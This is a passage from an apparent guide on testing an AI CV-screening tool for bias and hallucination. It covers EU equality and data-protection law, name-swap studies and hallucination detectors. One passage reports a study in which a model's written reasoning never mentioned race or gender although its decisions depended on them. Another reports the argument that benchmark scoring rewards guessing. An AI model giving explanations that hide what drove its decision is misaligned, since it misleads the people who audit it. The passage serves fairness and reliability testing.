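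The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It answered yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. The 2023 model also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

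Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal. This is plausible, though only one model represents the earlier period. The useful finding for a provider is that the models differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a bigger model from the same family had no measurable gap. A bias test on one language model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement.

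That experiment used bare profiles and short instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on a task closer to real recruitment. They used real CVs from information technology, changed the names, and told the models in four different ways not to discriminate. In the simple version of the task, these instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero.

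The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings, the same models now invited some groups to interview more often than others. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With the text from Meta's careers page, three leading commercial models of the time had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, the differences reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

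The gaps were also hard to predict. With the Meta text, they disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, and returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing every phrase about diversity from the company description made little difference. Even without names, membership of the alumni network of a university attended mainly by Black students was enough to produce a racial gap.

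Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. A provider that asked its tool to justify each score and checked the justifications for prejudice would have found none.

The size of the gaps may not carry over, because both experiments used American categories and the 2025 models are now well behind the best ones. The lesson about method still applies, so the software company should test the tool with the employer's actual job advertisement, company description and selection rules, and test it again for an employer whose texts are very different. In both studies, most of the gaps also disadvantaged the groups a tester might expect a tool to favour, so the test must look for differences in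 either direction.

### Comparing the wording of summaries

Candidates with equal scores may still be treated unequally if the recruiter also reads a summary of each CV. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 982,656 summaries of artificial CVs with names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the candidate suited the job.

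The facts stayed largely the same whatever the candidate's name. Average length differed by less than one word, and average tone hardly changed. The assessments varied more, mainly at the extremes, where a few candidates received noticeably different wording. This variation did not consistently favour any group. Nghiem and colleagues call it symmetric instability and warn that ordinary fairness audits, which compare group averages, might miss it.

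To separate the effect of the name from random variation, they compared the overlap in wording between summaries of the same CV under different names with the overlap between two runs under the same name. They measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Overlap was slightly lower when the name changed.

As with invented degrees, word overlap can miss the one word that matters, such as when one assessment says "reasonable match for the role" and the other says "strong match for the role". The software company could still use overlap to find suspicious pairs of assessments, then have people rate them without seeing the names.

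Suppose reviewers rate the assessments for 500 CVs on a five-point scale. When the company runs each CV twice under the same name, the rating shifts by two points or more in 15 cases. When it changes the name between runs, the rating shifts that much in 35 cases. If half of the 20 additional shifts help women and half help men, the average gap is zero, but about 20 people would still have received a markedly better or worse assessment because of a name. The company should therefore report how many results change as well as the net difference between groups.

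Name tests also miss some kinds of bias. A tool that penalises career breaks will treat "Anna" and "Thomas" identically on the same CV, but it will reject more women in practice because more women take such breaks. The company can test for this by adding 18 months of parental leave to a CV while keeping the total years of experience constant. It still needs the group measures from realistic applications to find causes it has not thought of.

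### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can appear fair to women and to migrants separately and still treat migrant women badly. For example, a tool might screen four groups of 250 equally qualified applicants and shortlist 35% of local women and 35% of migrant men, but only 25% of migrant women and 25% of local men. Comparing applicants by sex alone or by migrant status alone would show no difference, because the rate is 30% for women, men, migrants and locals.

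Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, criticises fairness research for often comparing only one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists many more traits, including language, disability, age and social origin, and some countries add others. Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for example, include trade union membership, which a CV can easily reveal. A provider that sells in several countries may therefore need a longer list of comparisons than one based only on its own country's law.

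Combining traits quickly makes the groups too small to measure. Six traits with two categories each make 64 combinations, so a test with 1,600 CVs would have an average of 25 in each. Groups defined by a single trait can also be too small. If the test had included 50 women instead of 500, with 12 on the shortlist, their selection rate would still have been 24%, but shortlisting three more would have raised it to 30% and closed the gap with men.

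In one of ISO/IEC's worked examples, a lender allows rejection rates to differ by two percentage points and accepts a system that rejects 12% of immigrants and 10% of others. With only 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in favour of immigrants to 11 points against them, so the result does not show that the system meets the limit.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Among 64 comparisons at the 5% level, about three would look significant by chance even if the tool were fair. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant. The correction also makes real bias harder to detect in small groups, so the company should choose the most important combinations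 in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

Paired tests avoid part of the difficulty, because testers can write as many CVs for migrant women as they need. For measures that depend on real applicants, the company can combine results from several employers or months if the jobs and the tool versions are similar enough.

### Searching without group labels

The company often will not know its applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, and the law restricts when it may collect such data. It can still search for clusters of similar applicants whom the tool treats badly. ISO/IEC suggest clustering and visual methods for finding imbalances in training data and in a system's predictions, but do not give a detailed procedure.

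To search for bias in the recruitment tool, the company could describe each CV by features such as the length of career gaps, the number of employers, the languages listed and the file format. A clustering program would then take the applicants whom the panel considered qualified and sort them into groups with similar features. For each group, the company would calculate how often the tool rejected these applicants.

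In the earlier test, the tool missed 224 of the 560 qualified applicants, or 40%. Suppose one cluster contains 50 qualified people with long career gaps and several part-time jobs, and the tool missed 35 of them, or 70%. Many could be carers, so the company could test whether the tool puts carers at a disadvantage by adding and removing career gaps in other CVs.

A program that searches enough clusters will always find one with a bad result. The company must therefore repeat the measurement on a second set of new CVs. If the tool misses 39 of 60 similar applicants in that set, the pattern is probably real. If it misses 25, the first result was probably due to chance.

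Searching for clusters without labels has two limits. A cluster may have nothing to do with a protected trait, as when a tool misreads an unusual file format. And if the tool disadvantages people whose CVs otherwise look like everyone else's, their cases will be scattered across the clusters and no cluster will stand out. The method is a useful addition, but it cannot show that a particular group is treated fairly.

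### Does a good ratio satisfy equality law?

EU equality law applies alongside the AI Act and sets different tests. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A single applicant can prove it without group statistics. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with such a trait at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it.

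In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that no single measure can reproduce this test. European courts judge equality case by case, so the people they compare, the size of the disadvantage they require and the reasons they accept can all vary. The example's ratio of 0.80 would just satisfy the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, but that rule is not a safe limit in the EU.

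The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Suppose the 1,500 applicants in the example had applied for two jobs:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Office administrator | 280 of 800 (35%) | 90 of 250 (36%) |
| Project manager | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |
| Both jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

Women do slightly better than men for each job but clearly worse overall, because half of the women applied for the job with fewer places. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A court would see no disadvantage to women if it examined the selection for one job, but it might see one if it examined all of the employer's recruitment.

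Justification matters just as much, and the tool's figures can't establish it because it depends on what the job requires. A ratio of 0.80 could be lawful if it resulted from a licence that the work required, while there could be unlawful discrimination even at 0.95 if the remaining gap came from a rule about unbroken employment that the job didn't require.

Technical documents do not always follow EU law. One ISO/IEC example of bias with a positive effect is a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for past under-representation. The Court of Justice has allowed such preferences only under narrow conditions, including comparable qualifications and an individual assessment of each candidate. A software company that copied the example could expose its customers to claims from rejected candidates. Davis and Schmidt report that the Commission has tried to prevent the uncritical use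 of ISO material that conflicts with the Act.

They also doubt that a European standard can close the gap. If it is too vague, it will give providers little guidance, and if it is too prescriptive, it will not suit the variety of AI systems and social values.

Fixed measures are still useful, because a provider cannot get a court ruling before each release, and without a threshold set in advance it could explain away every gap it found. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a common statistical starting point for courts and companies, which compares groups within relevant categories, such as applicants for the same job, but they object to treating the resulting figure as the final decision on whether a system discriminates.

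The company can therefore use its limits to trigger reviews. It might review the tool whenever the ratio of selection rates or true positive rates falls below 0.90, or when a paired test shows a significant difference in either direction. The early version in the example would be reviewed because its selection-rate ratio is 0.80, even though it treats qualified women and men equally. The reviewers, including someone who knows equality law, would then ask who decided which applicants were qualified, which criteria produced the gap, and whether the employer could fill the job equally well using criteria that disadvantaged fewer women.

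A passing result should not prevent a review if other evidence warrants one. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) explains that equality bodies can handle complaints, open inquiries and go to court over algorithmic discrimination. If such a body asks why the tool rejected a particular applicant after parental leave, a ratio of 0.96 from the name test will not explain the rejection. The company might be able to explain it with a record of how it tested career breaks and why the job required the criteria it kept.

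## When may sensitive personal data be used to test for bias?

To compare how a system treats different groups, a provider must know who belongs to them. For example, to check whether its recruitment tool shortlists qualified applicants of Turkish origin less often than others, the software company needs to know which applicants are of Turkish origin. Applicants rarely mention this in their CVs, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from collecting or using such information unless an exception applies. All figures given below for the tool are invented.

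Leaving ethnicity out of a system does not rule out ethnic bias, because proxies for ethnicity may remain. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example based on a Dutch audit. A government agency looks for fraud among students with grants, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. The agency does not use ethnicity, but the combination of these details might still lead it to single out students of a particular origin. To find out, it has to compare the details with the students' actual ethnicity.

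The GDPR's ban covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The EU's equality directives protect six traits, and van Bekkum notes that four of them fall under the ban: ethnic origin, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. The other two, sex and age, are ordinary personal data.

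### What Article 4a allows

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, replaced it with a broader exception in Article 4a.

Paragraph 1 allows providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" use special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. Paragraph 2 gives the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Paragraph 2 covers the employer that uses the recruitment tool. It would also cover a city that uses a low-risk tool to score permit applications, an example from recital 9.

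A provider of a high-risk system must look for bias anyway, and paragraph 1 lets it use sensitive data to do so. Paragraph 2 expressly creates no duty to test for bias. The employer may therefore check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but failing to check does not breach Article 4a. Equality law still applies to the employer's hiring decisions.

Article 4a already applies, although the duties in Article 10 do not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027. Parliament and the Council wanted providers to be able to prepare for them lawfully.

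Even when the ban is lifted, the GDPR still requires a legal ground for using any personal data. Van Bekkum, writing about the old Article 10(5), considered a legal obligation the most plausible ground, since providers have to examine their data for bias. That argument is weaker until the obligation takes effect, and it does not help the employer, which has no such obligation under the AI Act. The provider and the employer may both have to rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. They would then have to inform applicants and let them object, and van Bekkum warns that too many objections could make the data unrepresentative.

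### Six conditions and the records they call for

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions in paragraph 1. The article expressly requires documentation only of access to the data and the reasons for using them, but a company could hardly prove that it met the other conditions without written evidence.

| Condition | Suitable record |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | A comparison of the alternatives, with test results and the question each left open |
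| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | A description of how codes replace names, who holds the key and what prevents copying into development files |
| (c) Strict access controls and confidentiality | A list of authorised people, their signed undertakings and a log of every access |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | A map of every computer system and supplier that handles the data |
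| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A deletion date set in advance and proof of deletion, including backups |
| (f) Reasons in the GDPR register of processing activities | An entry explaining why the use was strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

"Strictly necessary" is a demanding test. Van Bekkum draws on Court of Justice rulings that require a measure to be the least intrusive one that works and to have a precise purpose. In the register, "Testing the tool for bias" is too vague, and "Comparing the shortlisting rates of qualified applicants with and without a Turkish background, for office jobs, in version 3.2" would be much better.

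Condition (e) fits poorly with the repeated testing that a quality management system requires. If the company corrects a bias, deletes the ethnic data and then changes the language model six months later, it can't rerun the test and may have to collect the data again. It should at least keep the counts for each group, which identify nobody if the groups are large enough, so that an auditor can check the original calculation.

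Condition (d) appears to prevent the employer from sending the software company applicants' answers about their origin. This makes testing difficult because the employer has contact with the applicants, while the company has the expertise to run the test. The employer could instead keep the answers, calculate the shortlisting rates itself and send only the totals. The company must also keep the answers away from the supplier of the language model, which may receive the CVs whenever the tool runs.

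### How the rule changed

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) would have widened access to sensitive data for bias testing and lowered the standard for using it. The Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate.

| | Original Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Final Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
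| Deployers, and providers of other systems and models | No access | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination |

Two data protection bodies responded on 20 January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they supported wider access in principle but asked that the strict necessity test apply to everyone.

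Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports that the Council's compromise text of late January had already restored that standard for high-risk providers. Parliament's committees did the same in March. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports in *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that both institutions still required only that use by everyone else be "necessary and proportionate". The final text is stricter than either position and gives the authorities what they asked for.

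Parliament and Council followed the other recommendations less fully. The authorities wanted to allow the use of sensitive data for lower-risk systems only where the likely harm was "sufficiently serious". The final text names the kinds of harm but sets no minimum severity. The authorities also asked for specific examples of such systems, and recital 9 gives only the tools for permits and licences. They had warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether paragraph 2 created a duty to test, and the final text makes clear that it does not.

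### Is wider access a good idea?

The argument for it is that nobody can correct discrimination without first detecting it. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch dating app whose developer had to correct bias in its algorithm after a ruling by the national human rights institute. Dating apps are not high-risk, so the developer could not use Article 10(5) to obtain the data. The developer could now use paragraph 2. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that undetected bias may endanger more people than testing for it.

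The risk is that many more organisations will hold sensitive data. If fifty employers used the recruitment tool and each kept a file on its applicants' ethnic origin, there would be fifty more files to steal or misuse. Employers pose a particular risk because a recruiter who saw the file could use it to discriminate directly. The EDPB and EDPS worried about abuse for similar reasons and pointed out that exceptions to the ban should be narrow.

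Restoring the strict necessity requirement answers part of this objection. But Article 4a does not require an authority to approve the use beforehand, so each organisation first decides for itself whether its test is necessary. The protection depends heavily on whether data protection authorities inspect the records. On balance the wider access is justified, because bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system. An employer should still not collect ethnic data if its provider can answer the same question.

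### What can the alternatives show?

Condition (a) makes the company consider other data first. Each alternative answers some questions about bias and leaves others open.

The name tests described in the previous section use synthetic data, so they don't require data about anyone's real ethnicity. But they would miss a disadvantage that has a cause other than the name, such as the tool undervaluing foreign diplomas.

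Software can also generate an artificial population that resembles the real one. Van Bekkum points out that this requires a sample of real sensitive data, so the company may need the exception anyway. The artificial population also adds no new evidence about the group. If the generator learned from 300 real applicants, 30,000 artificial ones still reflect only the data from those 300.

**Anonymised data.** The GDPR does not apply to data that nobody can trace to a person. A table of shortlisting rates by ethnic group can reveal a gap, but someone must first have collected the underlying data lawfully. The company can't use the table to test a new version of the tool, because that requires the CVs. Removing names does not make a CV anonymous, since a list of employers and dates is often enough to identify someone.

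**Inferred membership.** Software can guess ethnic origin from names or addresses. This doesn't avoid the GDPR, because the Court of Justice treats data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive too. The guesses also tend to hide bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the tool shortlists 20% of them and 30% of the others. The software recognises 70% of the minority applicants and wrongly assigns 10% of the others to the minority:

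- Labelled as minority: 140 minority applicants and 80 others, of whom the tool shortlists 28 + 24 = 52, or 23.6%
- Labelled as other: 60 minority applicants and 720 others, of whom the tool shortlists 12 + 216 = 228, or 29.2%

The measured gap is 5.6 percentage points instead of the real 10, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.81 instead of 0.67. The company could correct for this if it knew how often the software guesses wrongly, but measuring that requires knowing some people's real ethnicity.

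The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data has an exception for explicit consent, so a company with valid consent does not need Article 4a to lift the ban. Van Bekkum doubts that consent is valid in many cases because of the power imbalance between the company and the person it asks. A job applicant, for example, may well fear that refusing will count against them.

Volunteers can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the tool shortlists 500 of 2,000 minority applicants, or 25%, and 30% of everyone else. The employer sends a questionnaire after the decision, and 40% of the shortlisted minority applicants reply but only 20% of the rejected ones. The employer then has replies from 200 shortlisted and 300 rejected minority applicants, an apparent shortlisting rate of 40%. If the other applicants' replies are representative, the tool will seem to favour the minority. Asking before the decision removes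 this particular distortion. A paid panel of people who are not applying for a job can consent more freely, but its members may differ from the employer's applicants.

**Statistics held by others.** A statistics office may publish the ethnic make-up of each postal district. Van Bekkum explains that such figures were probably unsuitable in the Dutch student case because they described the general population rather than students with grants. They would be no better for applicants to one employer. The office would be more useful if it could match the tool's decisions with its own records and return only the totals. Van Bekkum thinks providers could receive anonymised data from such bodies, which would keep the sensitive records where they already are. This works only if the office records the relevant trait, and many record country of birth rather than ethnicity.

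### Which tests does the recruitment tool need?

The company can test for differences by sex and age without relying on Article 4a. Many CVs contain a date of birth or a form of address, and the employer can ask for whatever is missing. The ordinary GDPR rules still apply, so the testers should keep these details in a separate file, use them only for the test and delete them afterwards.

For ethnic origin, the company should begin with name tests and a comparison of applicants with foreign and domestic diplomas. The Dutch auditors similarly looked at groups that the law does not specially protect when they lacked ethnic data. If the tool rejects qualified applicants with foreign diplomas far more often than those with domestic ones, the company can investigate straight away. But neither test measures how an ethnic group's qualified applicants fare overall, so the company needs real ethnic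 data to measure that.

The company needs data from only a sample of applicants, which Van Bekkum recommends because the GDPR requires companies to use as little data as possible. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap between shortlisting rates of 60% and 50% among qualified applicants, at the usual 5% significance level. If the minority makes up a tenth of qualified applicants, the company needs data from about 2,200 qualified applicants, including 220 from the minority. If a third of all applicants are qualified, it would have to ask roughly 6,600 of the year's 20,000 applicants, assuming they all answer.

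Bias against disabled applicants is harder to test for. Disability covers conditions as different as deafness, dyslexia and chronic illness, and a single average could hide a serious problem for one of them. The company can still learn a good deal from artificial CVs by adding spelling mistakes typical of dyslexia, a career gap for medical treatment or membership of an association for blind professionals, and checking whether the score changes. To learn how real disabled applicants fare, it would need health data, and there may be too few people with each condition for a reliable comparison.

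Even with the right data, the company may not be allowed to use it to test the tool itself. Van Bekkum read Article 10(5) as allowing providers to look for bias only in the data sets used for development, not within the model or through monitoring during use. Article 4a(1) refers to the same parts of Article 10, so the argument still applies. On this reading, the company could check whether its test CVs represent ethnic minorities but might not be allowed to compare the tool's scores across ethnic groups.

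A broader reading is more convincing, because the article permits bias detection "in relation to high-risk AI systems", and examining data without looking at results would miss much of the bias. The company should record this reasoning in its register. Paragraph 2 does not mention data sets, so the employer has a clearer right to compare results than the company that built the tool. Van Bekkum's complaint that deployers had no access is now out of date, but the ban on sharing remains, so the employer would have to do the calculation itself.

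## How are hallucinated outputs detected?

To test for hallucination, a provider needs only the output and the material it should be based on, which for the recruitment tool is the applicant's CV. Unlike a test for bias, this does not require knowing who belongs to which group. It does take a lot of reading, because most summaries are accurate and a false line looks just like a true one. Automatic methods can narrow the search, but people still have to check the results. As before, all figures for the recruitment tool are invented.

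### Unfaithful, false and incomplete output

An output can be unfaithful to its source but still true, as when a summary credits an applicant with a master's degree that she holds but left off her CV. It can also be faithful but false, as when the summary repeats an applicant's lie about having a doctorate. A company whose software summarizes CVs should test for faithfulness, since it can compare a summary with a CV but cannot investigate thousands of careers. A system that answers medical questions from memory has no source document to compare with its answers, so its testers have to look up the facts.

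A model may be much better at keeping to a supplied source than at answering factual questions from memory, or the reverse. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives separate scores for the two skills. GPT-5 scored 69.6% for keeping to a source and 55.8% for answering from memory, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4%. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more accurately from memory but was no better at keeping to a source, which is the skill that matters for CVs.

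Testers can find invented content by checking each statement in the summary against the CV. To find omissions, they need to check whether each item in the CV appears in the summary. Most automatic detectors examine only what the system wrote, so they will not detect a missing nursing licence unless testers reverse the comparison.

### Why models invent things

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the text, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones. They prove that for facts of this kind, the error rate after the first stage should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20%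 of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues use this link to prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false. A model must therefore make errors when it writes about facts it cannot reliably judge, such as rarely mentioned birthdays.

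Later training could teach a model to say that it does not know, but companies that tune models to score well on the usual tests are in effect training them to guess. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

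The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test instructions and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect −1 point from answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it does better to abstain.

This theory deals mainly with facts recalled from memory, whereas the recruitment tool is given the CV. The tendency to complete an answer could still carry over. If a CV gives no end date for a job, the tool might supply a plausible one because a sentence with a date is more ordinary than one with a gap. Kalai and colleagues also argue, against the common view, that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system that answered only a fixed set of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a system might not be very useful, but a provider still cannot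 excuse invented degrees as unavoidable.

### Checking each claim against the source

The most direct method imitates a careful reader:

1. Split the summary into single claims. "She led six engineers in Hamburg until 2022" contains at least three, about the size of the team, the place and the end date.
2. Find the passages of the CV that bear on each claim.
3. Have a language model decide whether those passages entail the claim (it must be true if they are), contradict it or leave it open.
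4. Flag the summary if the CV contradicts any claim or leaves it open.

This shows the reviewer which line to look at. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for one checker of this general type. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty texts a checker catches and the share of sound texts it passes. Another such checker reached an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC, the most common measure in this field, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

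Claim checkers tend to reject legitimate conclusions that the source doesn't state outright, such as "ten years' experience" when the CV only gives dates that add up to it. Small error rates also add up across a summary. If a summary contains 15 claims and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones, it will flag about 26% of sound summaries. And if the software jumbled a two-column CV when extracting the text, a checker that reads the same jumbled text will miss the resulting mistakes.

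### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has no basis for a detail often produces a different one each time, so the repeated runs that test consistency can also expose invented details. If the summaries of a CV all say that a job ended in 2021, the date passes, but if they give 2019, 2021 and 2022, someone should check the dates against the CV.

As in the consistency tests, differences in wording alone should not count. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement between meanings. Their method samples about ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

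*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats. If seven answers say 2021, two say 2022 and one says 2019, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers were different and 0 if they were all the same, even if they were all false.

That simple version needs only the answers, while the full version also weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

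The method typically fails when a model repeats the same error, as with the ten identical falsehoods that scored zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. If the recruitment tool reads every "BSc (Hons)" as a master's degree, all the samples will agree. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes a similar point, that a model can produce an invalid explanation with high statistical confidence. Grouping mistakes can also cause false alarms, as when the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

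Longer texts need an extra step, because two accurate summaries of the same CV may mention different jobs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they used a model to write questions that the claim would answer. They then generated new answers to those questions and compared them.

A later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mostly with small open models. With five samples per answer, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries. This may be because it was applied to whole answers without first splitting them into single facts. The software company should therefore use the method on single facts, such as the end date of a job.

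### Probing a model's internal activations

While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether the output is false. To build one, researchers collect outputs that have been labeled true or false, either by people or by comparison with reference answers. They record the activations for each output and train the classifier to separate the two sets. Running the trained probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

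Probes scored highest in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but their advantage shrank on summaries, where the best reached 0.68. Access to a model's internals did not always help much. On one model, detectors with this access averaged 0.650, while those that used only its output probabilities averaged 0.646.

A probe is most likely to fail on material unlike its training examples. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from one set of questions and used it on another, its performance dropped. A probe trained on English engineers' CVs might do badly on German nurses' CVs, and a new language model would require a new probe. The software company would also need its supplier's cooperation, since customers normally cannot access the activations of a model that runs on the supplier's servers.

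### Using a second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the CV, the summary and a written definition of hallucination, and lists any statements it classifies as unsupported. It can check the text one claim at a time or all at once.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) required answers about law, medicine and research to cite sources, and evaluated each answer with a multi-step judge. The judge extracts individual claims with their citations. It then searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages. With these, it checks whether the cited source exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim.

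The judge matched the labels agreed by two human annotators on whether the source existed for 97.0% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 87.9%. An older judge that read only search-result snippets matched the labels on support for 81.8%. This is a good reason to give the recruitment tool's judge the whole CV rather than a few selected lines.

A judge model can share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If the same language model writes and judges the summaries, it may misread an unfamiliar diploma the same way both times. The company should use a different model as the judge, keep its version fixed during a test, and try it on summaries containing errors that testers inserted. Asking the original model how confident it is would be cheaper but works badly. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56 for these confidence statements on summaries.

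### Human annotators and a comparison of costs

Every automatic detector needs human labels, if only to measure how well it works, but labelling by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check a little over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours. The students agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, so human labels are not a perfect standard. Reviewers also tend to lose attention when nearly everything they read is correct.

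| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Output and source | A short check for every claim | AUROC 0.87, cited in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* |
| Comparing sampled answers | Output | Several extra runs | AUROC 0.82, on maths problems (Li and colleagues) |
| Semantic entropy | Output; probabilities optional | Several extra runs and comparisons of meaning | AUROC 0.76, on multilingual multiple-choice questions (Li and colleagues) |
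| Probe | Internal activations | Labelled training examples | AUROC 0.93, on choosing and using software tools (Li and colleagues) |
| Model judge | Output and source | Calls to a second model, and searches if needed | 88% agreement with people on whether a source supports a claim (Fan and colleagues) |
| Human annotators | Output and source | Hours of skilled work | 92.5% agreement between two annotators (Fan and colleagues) |

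The rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Li and colleagues also had a language model label the answers as true or false, so their scores partly measure agreement with that model. None of their 16 detectors scored above 0.70 on summaries. For a company that licenses its language model, the practical choice is to check claims with a judge that reads the CV, backed by human annotators. Repeated runs are useful for checking single facts that remain in doubt.

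### How much is a warning worth?

Suppose the recruitment tool writes 10,000 summaries, of which 300 are faulty. A detector catches 80% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 240 faulty summaries and 485 sound ones, 725 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged summaries that are faulty, is 240 ÷ 725, or 33%.

Reviewers will find nothing wrong with two out of three flagged summaries. Checking all 725 at six minutes each still takes only about 73 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the full 10,000. But a reviewer who has just found no faults in ten flagged summaries may skim the eleventh. It would help to tell reviewers to expect about one fault in three warnings, and to include some known errors to see if they catch them.

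The other 60 faulty summaries have no warning. They make up 0.65% of the 9,275 unflagged summaries, above the 0.5% limit that the software company derived from its estimate of wrongful rejections.

The detector's precision falls as the tool produces fewer faulty summaries. With only 100 faulty summaries, the same detector would raise 575 warnings, of which 80 (14%) would be correct. Cutting false alarms improves precision more than catching extra faults does. In the original example, if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of sound summaries instead of 5%, 240 of its 337 warnings (71%) would be correct.

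Most detectors in published tests would probably not catch 80% of faulty summaries while wrongly flagging only 5% of sound ones. That requires an AUROC of about 0.96 if the risk scores of faulty and sound summaries follow bell curves of equal width. The best AUROC for summaries in the comparison by Li and colleagues was 0.70. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC that wrongly flagged 5% of sound summaries would catch only 18% of faulty ones, and one warning in ten would be correct.

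### Measuring a rate

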